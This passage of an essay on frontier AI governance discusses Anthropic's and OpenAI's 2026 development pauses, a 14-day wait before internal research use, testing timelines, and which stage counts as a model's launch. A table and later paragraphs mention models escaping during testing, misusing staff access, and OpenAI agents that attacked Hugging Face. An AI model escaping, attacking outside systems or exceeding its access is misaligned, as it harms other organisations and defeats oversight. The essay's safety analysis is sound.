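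Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, using a more specific criterion. Its classifiers for detecting misuse had not reached the standard that Amodei thought more capable models required. The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and it has already delayed some launches. Johnson reported that Anthropic had separately restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

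Amodei did not publish a pass mark for the classifiers or a list of what had to be finished by January, so the company's leaders will decide whether their own progress is satisfactory. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had criticized earlier, temporary slowdowns on similar grounds. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

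In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping AI development, arguing that a halt would be infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely, and promises that Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe that safe development is impossible. Anthropic also aims to influence other companies by example, partly because skilled people prefer to work for responsible developers.

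Amodei also wants the law to require slower development. One way is to limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. He prefers to block the training or deployment of new models until matching safeguards are ready, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. He suggested that Congress could let a federal center decide when a pause was justified. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

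Anthropic's competitors can keep training during its delay, so the delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities across the industry. But six weeks could be long enough to fix a security flaw or finish a better monitoring system, which would help even if dangerous capabilities arrived on nearly the same date. Anthropic's leaders argued in February that stopping alone would do little good, but they have now shown that they can accept a short, costly delay without waiting for rivals to do the same.

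### Fixed waiting periods

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. According to Lotz, Amodei called this a small first step toward a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

A fixed wait would slow research proportionally more as that research gets faster. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days and would otherwise immediately use each one to help develop the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 percent. If AI shortened the cycle to 28 days, the same wait would lengthen it by 50 percent. The rule also avoids the hardest question in the safety frameworks, which is whether the model has crossed a threshold.

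The wait covers only one kind of internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that companies should delay a public release only if they also delay development and internal deployment. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had by then kept from the public for four months. If staff can keep using such a model to build its successor, delaying the public release does little to slow the most dangerous research. The delay also keeps outsiders from seeing how capable the company's AI has become.

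A fixed wait before all internal deployment would deal with this more directly, because testers could examine the model before employees gave it access to code, data and other company systems. It would also have a bigger drawback, because it would delay safety researchers and security staff who could use the model to find flaws. An exception for safety work would be reasonable, but a company could be tempted to label a lot of ordinary research as safety work.

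Existing guidance suggests that Anthropic's two-week wait is too short for a full assessment. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, quotes the European Union's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days (four weeks) is considered appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, gives a similar minimum for substantially new systems. METR had four weeks of access to GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented period among recent models.

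A waiting period also has to start at a clear moment. Developers save intermediate versions of a model throughout training, and staff could use one of those for research before the 14 days begin. A strict rule would cover those versions too. Even then, the wait would only provide time, and the company would still need to give testers access and be willing to act on what they found.

### What counts as the launch

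Nobody could turn off the Shuttle's boosters once they lit, so NASA could put its final check immediately before ignition. An AI model can cause harm at several stages, and the 2026 decisions included holds at most of them.

| Stage | What can already go wrong | Holds in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Thieves steal the weights | Anthropic's next model, for at least six weeks |
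| Reinforcement learning and testing | The model escapes and attacks outside systems | OpenAI's two-week pause, its delayed large run, and the September pause |
| Use by the company's staff | The model misuses its access to company systems | OpenAI's long-running model; one Anthropic model |
| Research on the next model | Abilities improve faster than safeguards | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Access for selected users | A trusted user misuses the model, or someone steals that user's account | Astra's advanced hacking abilities |
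| General release | Anyone can try to misuse the model | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and new Anthropic models |

People easily confuse these stages. Johnson wrote at the start of the article that Anthropic had delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks, but Anthropic had instead postponed training its next one. Someone who read only that Anthropic had "paused" a model could not tell whether its employees were still using it.

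The most useful definition of a launch depends on which harm a company is trying to prevent. For misuse by the public, the launch is when the public can first use the model, whatever the company calls the release. For a model that might attack other systems on its own, the launch is the first time it runs with a possible route to the internet. By that definition, OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face when it started the test, so the go/no-go decision should have come before the test.

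OpenAI could give Astra to selected organizations, watch what happened and then widen access. NASA had no real equivalent for a Shuttle flight, because it could not send the crew part of the way to orbit to test the joints. Staged access is therefore a good reason to accept more uncertainty at an early stage than NASA should have accepted for Challenger. But each stage has to last long enough for the company to learn from it. A few days between the first organizations and millions of customers may be enough to find common faults, but probably not rare ones.

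Companies can also reverse some decisions. OpenAI could restart a paused training run, and it can stop an individual task, tighten Astra's refusals or withdraw the model from its servers. But nobody can undo a break-in at another company, and a developer cannot recall stolen or published weights. Irreversible steps therefore need the strictest gates, and some of them come long before a release.

More gates do not guarantee more safety. Thiokol agreed to drop the O-ring problem from one tracking system partly because it expected the readiness reviews to catch the problem, but they did not. An AI company could make the same mistake if its testers assume the release team will examine a problem, while the release team assumes a model already in use by employees must have passed. To avoid this, someone at each gate needs to know which problems earlier reviewers left open and have the authority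 to stop the model.
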